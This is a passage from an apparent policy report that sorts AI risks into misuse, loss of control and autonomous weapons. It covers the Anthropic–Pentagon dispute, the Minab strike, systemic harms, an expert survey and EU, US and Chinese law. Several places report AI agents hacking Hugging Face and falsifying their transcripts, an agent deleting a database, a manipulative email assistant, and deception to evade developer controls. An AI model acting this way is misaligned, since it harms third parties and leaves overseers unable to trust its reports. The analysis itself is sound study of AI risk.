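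On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority emphasised that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over Claude's use in a current operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The law in this case covers sabotage by "any person", while the law in the California case refers to "an adversary".

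The two courts read some of the same events differently. The California court attributed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It traced the disagreement over an operation to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

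At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018.

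The dispute shows how much the label "misuse" can depend on a contract. If the department had built Claude into an autonomous weapon in breach of the contract, the weapon's strikes would have been misuse as Shah and colleagues define it, because they went against the developer's wishes. The same strikes would have been ordinary military operations if Anthropic had deleted the clause, although the danger to civilians would have been the same.

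Anthropic's contract did not bind OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A refusal to sell can still delay the Pentagon if the alternatives are worse, and Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But only a law or a military rule would prevent the Pentagon from using any company's model in this way, whether officials called the danger misuse or an autonomous weapon.

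### Crises that machines escalate

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm was false and reported it as such. The fault lay in one system, so better engineering could have removed it, and Petrov had a few minutes to think.

Two systems can also escalate a crisis even if neither is faulty. Suppose rival states both program their border defences to answer an attack with 20% more force than they received, because they think this will deter the enemy. If each reply takes five seconds, the tenth is about six times as strong as the first shot, and the twentieth, after 100 seconds, is about 38 times as strong. If both systems answered with 20% less force, the exchange would die out. Testing either system alone would not reveal the problem, because each works as designed.

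Better testing of each weapon would therefore prevent the malfunction but not the escalation between working systems. To prevent the escalation, the two states would need to limit automatic replies or require a person's approval for any reply after the first. Stock exchanges solve a similar problem by pausing trading when prices fall too fast, but an exchange can impose a pause on every trader. An army that pauses alone may fear that its rival will keep firing.

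Software that only gives advice could also make a crisis worse. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes a study of how models respond to foreign policy crises, based on 66,473 data points. The Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. In a follow-up study of seven models, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of cases. Some models also recommended escalation more often when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. An official could not detect this bias from a single recommendation.

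Several of these models are long out of date, and their test answers are weak evidence of what officials would do with the advice. The results are still a good reason to test any model for such biases before a government relies on it in a crisis, as CSIS proposes.

CSIS also wants the United States and China to set up a permanent channel for AI incidents. Leaders could use it to find out whether an apparent signal reflected official policy, a machine error or manipulation by a third party. The source of the risk could matter more here than anywhere else. A government might answer a deliberate attack with force, but after a machine error it would do better to hold its fire while the other side shut the system down. If a third party had manipulated the system, both governments would be looking for the same culprit. The channel would work only if each government believed the other's explanation,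 which could be hard because a government that had ordered an attack could blame its software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

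The school stood next to an Iranian military base, and its building had once been part of the base. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause. In July, sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

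The suspicion that AI contributed to the strike centres on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces relied on this decision-support system to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. Fox News reports that the US military confirmed its use of advanced AI tools in the war and said that humans make the final decisions. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts blame over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and the ignored warnings.

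No public evidence establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or processed the outdated record. It is also not publicly known who approved the strike, how long that person considered it or whether they saw an alert. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

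Four months after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the investigation's findings. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November. Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated, but there is much less evidence about AI. If the reported alerts existed, at least one piece of software gave officers a reason to check.

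The Minab strike is the hardest case to sort because it resembles all three categories without fitting any of them. The officers apparently meant to hit a military base, which is a lawful target, so the strike was not misuse. Nobody has shown that software acted against its users' wishes, as it would in a loss of control. The military says a person made the decision, so by its account the missile was not an autonomous weapon. If a person did approve the target, a treaty requiring human approval of every target would not have prevented the strike.

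On the public evidence, Maven may have had nothing to do with the school, may have produced targets faster than the staff could check them, or may have recommended the school as a target. In each case, up-to-date information about the building would probably have prevented the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires whether or not an army uses AI.

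The investigation's findings could still affect what else the military should change. If Maven recommended the school, engineers would need to find out why it relied on an old record. If the problem was speed, the military would need more people to check targets or would have to strike fewer of them. If an analyst needs half an hour to re-check one target, re-checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working for 24 hours. That is a modest number for a large military, especially if it does some of the checking before a war begins.

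A hurried officer can dismiss an alert, so the software could instead withhold any target with old data until a second person had confirmed what was there. This would slow some urgent strikes, but a building that has stood for years will usually still be there an hour later.

### Which overlaps change the response?

Putting a case in a second category is useful when it adds a measure that the first would have missed. Anthropic's test incidents, the AI system with an accomplice and the deliberate release all need measures against both people and AI systems. Armed groups' drones remain a matter for the police, but autonomy changes the defences a city needs. In a military crisis, the cause determines whether a government should retaliate, wait or look for a third party.

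Putting the Pentagon dispute or Minab in a second category changes little except the label. Calling military use of Claude "misuse" would not give Anthropic any power over the department's other suppliers. Old intelligence would still need to be checked before a strike, whether Minab is classed as an AI failure, a human error or a weapons problem.

| Case | Who intended what? | What failed? | What would have prevented it, or could? | Does the overlap change the response? |
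|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test incidents | Testers wanted attacks on fictional targets | Isolation from the internet, and the models' judgement | Proper isolation, clear limits, hacking filters | Yes, a misuse filter also stops an agent |
| AI system that recruits a criminal | The criminal wants the model; the system acts against its developer | Alignment and security | Monitoring together with security for the weights | Yes, stopping either partner is enough |
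| Agent released on purpose | A person wants it to run uncontrolled | Checks on the user | Refusals and identity checks before release; shutting down copies afterwards | Yes, the measures change at release |
| Armed group's autonomous drone | The group wants to kill | Nothing in the drone | Policing, control of explosives, physical defences | Partly, because jamming no longer works |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The department wants all lawful uses; Anthropic wants two limits | Contract talks; no strike or surveillance was at issue in court | A law or military rule that covers every supplier | No, mainly the label |
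| Escalation by a malfunction | Nobody wants a war | One system | Testing, and time for a person to check | Yes, a government should wait before retaliating |
| Escalation between working systems | Each state wants to deter the other | Nothing in either system alone | Agreed limits on automatic replies, and a crisis channel | Yes, testing each weapon is not enough |
| Minab school strike | Officers apparently meant to hit a military base | Old intelligence and ignored warnings; the role of AI is not established | A compulsory check of old data | No, mainly the label |

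## Which AI risks do the three categories leave out?

The three categories leave out AI risks that involve no attacker, no weapon and no AI system that is hard to switch off. For example, employers may replace workers with AI because their competitors do, or a government may watch its citizens with software that works as intended.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They ask whether a single group created the technology. If so, they ask whether that group expected a major effect on society, whether it foresaw a substantial risk, whether it intended harm and whether it was acting for a state.

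| Who is behind the harm? | Example from Critch and Russell | Do the three categories cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| No single group | Trading programs that together crash the stock market | No |
| A group that expected little effect | A free advice chatbot that more than half of people in their twenties end up using | No |
| A group that expected good effects | An email assistant that makes its users distrust one another | Only if nobody can regain control of it |
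| A group that accepts harm as a side effect | A company that profits from problems its own software creates | No |
| Criminals | A delivery drone refitted to carry explosives | Yes, as misuse |
| A state | Armed drones that kill large numbers of people | Yes, as misuse or autonomous weapons |

Each question has only two answers, so every harm fits somewhere in the table. Critch and Russell admit that covering every harm is not enough to make a list useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover them all. Their list is more useful because it draws attention to harms that have no culprit, or whose culprit meant well.

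In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 of 1,781 documents from the academic literature and drew from them 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk. The categories include loss of control and warfare because the taxonomy follows the EU's definition of systemic risk, but about ten of the 13 lie mostly outside the three security categories, such as those on the economy, the environment, democracy and power. Uuk and colleagues record what researchers have written and do not judge how plausible each risk is.

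### Mistakes without an attacker

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which X-rays a doctor should read first. The developer trained it on images from new machines, so it performs badly on images from an old machine in one ward. It puts a patient with a collapsed lung at the back of the queue, and the patient dies waiting. Nobody attacked the hospital, and its staff can turn the software off that afternoon.

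A product can also do harm while scoring well on everything its developer measures. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a company with more than a billion users releases an assistant that drafts emails and explains why each draft is a good idea. The company measures how much people use the assistant but not how it affects them. The assistant learns from whether users send its drafts. Users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might take offence, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. Over several years, they become more secretive and easier to offend.

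The advice chatbot in the table goes wrong for a different reason. Its developers test it for six months on individuals, who like it and rarely regret using it. Once it is popular, it gives the same advice to whole groups of friends, who then encourage one another to leave their jobs or courses. Testing it on more individuals would not have revealed the problem, because the harm depends on how many people in the same group use it.

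Policymakers could include these cases by widening loss of control into a category of malfunctions, as Bengio and colleagues do, though most of these cases need better product testing and compensation for victims, not emergency plans. They don't fit under misuse, because nobody meant any harm.

### Harm from competition

In the "flash crash" of 2010, share-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash, but one trader's orders could have such a large effect only because other companies' programs responded so quickly. Pausing trading protects the market regardless of who places the first order.

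Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 structural argument generalises from such cases. When incentives push everyone to take risks, an investigator may find a culprit or a faulty system and still miss the cause.

Suppose ten AI developers each decide whether to spend two extra months testing a new model. A developer that skips the tests reaches customers sooner and gains $100 million at its rivals' expense. It also adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost society $50 billion. The developer would have to pay a tenth of that, so its expected bill from the added risk is $50 million, and it does better by skipping the tests whatever its rivals do. If all ten skip them, no developer gains on the others, and the expected cost to society is about $5 billion.

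After an accident, an investigator might correctly find that a developer had skipped its tests and that the tests might have caught the fault. But if a court closed that developer down, the other nine and any company that replaced it would face the same incentives. A government could change those incentives by requiring all ten to test. It could also make developers pay for more than a fifth of any damage they cause, so that testing would be cheaper than skipping tests, provided they had the money or insurance to pay.

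The argument doesn't excuse the developer, which could have run the tests and accepted the loss. Liability also works only if a court can establish who caused the accident. It is therefore still necessary to identify who was responsible, as well as to examine the incentives.

Critch and Russell carry the same reasoning further in a story they call "the production web". Companies buy software that helps managers, then let it replace the managers. Companies that keep human staff fail because they cannot match the prices of fully automated ones. The automated companies deal mainly with one another because they all work fast, until a group of them can mine, build and transport everything it needs without people. These companies no longer have a commercial reason to look after anyone, and they use up farmland and drinking water. By then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily.

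The story is speculative, since it assumes that machines can do almost any job and that governments fail to act for years. It still shows how people could lose control of an economy without any single company setting out to take it. Policymakers could widen the loss-of-control category to include this, but an off switch or better training for one system would barely help, because the other companies would carry on. Critch and Russell propose institutions that would monitor the combined effects of algorithms worldwide and check whether people could still redirect them. They compare this to food regulation, which protects people from traces of lead too small for them to notice.

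### Job loss and dependence

When a company automates jobs, the software usually works as the company intended. Uuk and colleagues list AI's ability to automate jobs as a source of economic disruption and inequality. The harm depends on how many companies automate and how fast, since 50 accountants in a town can find new work over ten years more easily than 5,000 can in one year.

None of the three categories could include job loss without losing its meaning, because employers who replace accountants with software control that software and generally break no law. Retraining and unemployment insurance would help the accountants, but measures against hackers or runaway agents would not.

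Dependence can do harm even when the software is no worse than what it replaced. Suppose ten employers each use a different program to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If the errors are unrelated, almost every good applicant who applies to all ten will get past at least one program. If all ten employers buy the same program, the same 5% of good applicants are rejected by all ten. Uuk and colleagues call this reliance on a few dominant models "algorithmic monoculture".

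Critch and Russell describe how such errors could reinforce themselves. In their example, employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. People it marks as risky can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people, and the arrests make the original predictions look accurate.

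The loss-of-control category could cover some forms of dependence, such as that of the electricity company whose staff forgot how to run the grid. It is a poor fit for the case of the rejected applicants, because any employer could stop using the program at any time but has little reason to.

### Power over a country's own people

Just as AI lets an attacker manage with fewer accomplices, it could let a ruler track every critic in a large city without thousands of police officers and informers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader version of this argument. Governments and companies now need people's labour, thinking and consent, so people can resist by striking, shopping elsewhere or voting. If AI replaces what people contribute, these checks may weaken.

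Companies can also gain power over the public. The developer with the best model may attract the most customers and use their payments to buy the computing power for an even better one. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a company's automated experiments show that the company gains users when its users cause one another problems that only its tools can solve. Some employees object, but the practice is profitable. An outside auditor finds no proof of wrongdoing because the system is too opaque, and no law requires the company to make it understandable.

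A government's use of AI against its opponents could count as misuse if the definition includes governments, as Brundage and colleagues' does. But the government's surveillance may be legal, as with the purchased records that worried Amodei. The usual measures against misuse also depend on the police, who are unlikely to stop a government that commands them. Independent courts, a free press and elections are better suited to the problem.

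A company that grows powerful by selling a popular product is not misusing anything. Competition law can limit its power, but calling its success misuse would stretch the word to cover ordinary business.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks taken from the MIT repository. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

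The experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

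Survey respondents on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table shows seven of the risks. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade press report on the survey.

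| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures | Do the three categories cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Mostly |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | No |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | No |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | In severe cases, as loss of control |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | No |
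| False information | 12.8% | 7% | No |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or hacking, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. These and weapons rank highest in the table, so the three categories cover the risks that the experts thought most likely to end in catastrophe. But the margins are small, with a plausible range of 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for concentration of power.

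The three categories are less prominent when the risks are ranked in other ways. Three of the five risks with the highest average severity fall outside them: competition, concentration of power and false information. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures also fall outside them: concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment (11%). When all the experts could name up to three main concerns from the whole list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose concentration of power.

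Saeri and colleagues say several risks are hard to reduce because of structural causes, such as the advantage large companies get from owning more computing power. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, suggests that such risks may need competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards. The figures support this only in part. In the experts' estimates, pragmatic measures removed less than a third of the catastrophe risk from environmental harm but more than half of that from competition, the most clearly structural risk in the table. The survey did not specify the measures, so some experts may have been thinking of rules that would slow the race.

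The experts also judged that users and the public were most exposed to AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicines have a similar split, but there compulsory standards and liability make companies take account of the people they might harm. They consider the equivalent rules for AI undeveloped or missing. They also warn that when many organisations share responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it.

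### How far to trust the survey

The word "catastrophic" covers very different events. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that any of ten types of harm would reach, so a 17% chance of environmental catastrophe does not mean a 17% chance of a million deaths. PPC Land quotes a panellist who pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would exceed the survey's $1 million threshold for "substantial" harm, even if the rest of society gained. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, the threshold for a financial catastrophe, though few people would consider that as bad as a million deaths.

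The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some volunteered, and all rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues consider their own results consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which still allows a tenfold difference. About four-fifths of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only 34 considered themselves qualified to rate environmental harm.

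The percentages also cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues reject this reading because the experts did not estimate a combined probability and one disaster could count under several headings. For example, a war started by rival AI programmes might count under both competition and weapons.

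A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the results, asked how different the figures would be if they covered every cause, not only AI. If they would barely change, the reader suggested, AI might simply have become associated with the risks without increasing them. The survey cannot settle this because it has no comparison with a world without AI. It also did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. It is therefore good evidence that experts take risks outside the three categories seriously, but weak evidence about where a government should spend additional money.

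### Does a security list crowd out everyday harms?

Critics fear that lists of security risks draw attention away from harms people already suffer. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, cyberattacks and misuse get a quick response because they fit existing security policies and somebody is clearly responsible for dealing with them. The article cites the Trump administration's order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed alarm about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody is clearly responsible for tackling unfair hiring, job losses or concentration of power. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the expert survey and co-founded a company that sells AI governance software, told TechTarget that even a perfectly secure model may be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire.

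Even writers who take a broad view of AI risk sometimes name only a few categories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, describes AI risks as systemic. But when it advises officials to ask what kind of risk someone is worried about, its examples are accidents, misuse and loss of control.

This is evidence that security gets more attention, but not that it takes attention from anything else. Without a security list, officials might have neglected both kinds of harm. The case of Britain's AI Security Institute is more direct evidence, because the institute gained a team on criminal misuse at the same time as the government told it not to focus on bias. Comparing budgets and staff before and after such changes would show how often security takes attention from other harms.

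The case for a short list is that governments can agree on it more easily. Suppose two governments must accept or reject a list as a whole, and each item has an independent 80% chance of being acceptable to both. They would accept a list of three items about half the time, but a list of 13 only about one time in 18. Britain's narrow agenda at Bletchley helped bring rival governments together, and a debate about how each treats its own citizens might have kept some away.

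Governments may also leave out the risks they create themselves. A government that uses AI to watch its critics has little reason to put concentration of power on the agenda, even if the danger is serious.

Leaving risks off an international list does less damage if governments address them at home. A country can protect its workers, test hospital software and limit the power of its largest companies without a foreign government's consent, but it cannot end an international AI race alone. Competition between states is therefore the risk missing from the three categories that most belongs in international talks.

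## Which laws and institutions deal with each category?

Civilian regulators make rules for AI developers about loss of control and some kinds of misuse. Police and courts pursue people who misuse AI. Defence ministries and diplomats decide which weapons an army may use. Most civilian AI rules exclude defence, which leaves weapons to the military bodies.

### How civilian rules exclude military use

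The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, the Act can cover the police's use but not the army's. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exclusion: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for regulating military AI.

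The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as these comply with international law. The convention applies mainly to public authorities, so it covers some of the government misuse that security lists tend to omit. For example, a welfare agency that used AI to cut off its critics' benefits could breach the convention, though an intelligence agency that used AI to watch the same critics might claim the national security exemption.

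The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and limited its mandate to non-military matters. The International AI Safety Report also excludes autonomous weapons, though it can cover the use of chatbots by a state's hackers. So neither scientific assessment collects evidence on autonomous weapons, even though the diplomats negotiating over these weapons have little evidence to work with.

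### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that refuse, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

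The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has no category called misuse, but the first three risks are mostly forms of misuse, sorted by the damage they do. Only loss of control is defined by the model's relationship to the people in charge. The code lists possible causes of it, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

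A developer's duties begin long before anything goes wrong. It must write a safety framework, assess the four risks and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It must also report serious incidents, and the deadline for a first report depends on the damage:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
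- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The EU asks developers to consider the source of a risk when they assess a model, but the source hardly affects the deadline for reporting an incident. If a model blacked out a city, the developer would have two days to report it, whether a gang had used the model to do it or the model had acted by itself. The shared deadline is sensible because the cause may still be unknown two days after a blackout.

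Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines do not compensate victims, but a separate EU directive on product liability, which covers software, will let some of them claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

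### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

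- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is clearly misuse, and evading control is loss of control. The rule on cyberattacks and crimes could cover either, because it applies only when no person was supervising the model, whether or not anyone wanted the attack. People supervised the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude, so a similar campaign that did $2 billion of damage might fall outside the definition.

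The law also excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion is a version of the marginal-risk test that supporters of open models favour.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and summarise their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

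The law requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke it.

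A developer must report a loss of control if it causes even one injury, such as a broken arm. But if it caused $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the deception rule applied.

### Why the July attack fell outside SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception rule came closest to covering it, because some of the agents falsified their transcripts. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But the state would have had to show that the falsified transcripts materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

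*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This wording closely matches the July attack and sets no minimum for deaths or damage, but it would not cover an agent that deleted another company's data without reading it.

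Before passing the law, legislators changed it so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called its failure to cover the July attack a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

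California added to its rules on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. A software trade association objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

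### New York and Washington

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described the bill that became New York's RAISE Act as similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made the two laws more alike. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers much less time to report an incident than SB 53 does.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
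|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
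| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three use a threshold of computing power to decide which models are covered. Regulators can check this threshold easily, but it may miss a dangerous model that a developer trained efficiently.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In September 2026, OpenAI was still urging it to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and Newsom was calling for national rules, Xinhua reported. The Trump administration has relied on executive orders. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a later one arranged for the government to get early access to advanced models if developers agree.

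A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control, among other dangers. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", exceeds its intended scope or acts unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The agent that deleted a company's database in 2025 would count if the phrase about harm to humanity applies only to unpredictable behaviour, but almost nothing so far would count if it applies to the whole list.

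Federal criminal law covers misuse. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder uses AI, and so is making a biological weapon. But these offences generally require that a person acted intentionally or knowingly. That covers an extortion gang, but the offences are hard to apply to the July attack because nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to break into Hugging Face.

### How China sorts the same risks

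China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, divides risks by the stage at which they arise. Some are inherent in the technology, such as flawed models or poisoned training data. Others come from applying it, such as cyberattacks. A third group covers wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses.

The framework covers both misuse and loss of control, but neither is a main category. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that a future system might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Unlike the list of three, the framework has an obvious place for unemployment. It has no separate category for autonomous weapons and does not regulate the Chinese armed forces.

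The framework is guidance and carries no fines. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These checks take place before most people can use a service, so the state has more control over public chatbots than over models that companies only test internally.

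### What companies promise

SB 53 and the EU code both require developers to write safety frameworks, so the law's content depends largely on what companies choose to put in them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

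The frameworks deal with misuse much better than with loss of control. They concentrate on familiar dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. On loss of control, most set out hopes for research instead of commitments to take measures. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Weapons that armies use lawfully come up mainly in contracts and terms of use, such as the limits Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed.

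Many of the promises are hard to enforce. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Some measure their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

California's law may make this vagueness worse. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million if it breaks a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to "consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A regulator could remove the advantage of vague promises by setting minimum contents for frameworks, as the EU code partly does.

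The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a thin document could score poorly, and a company that ignores an excellent document could score well. The scores also date from December 2025, and OpenAI, for one, has been rewriting its framework since the July attack.

### California's case against OpenAI

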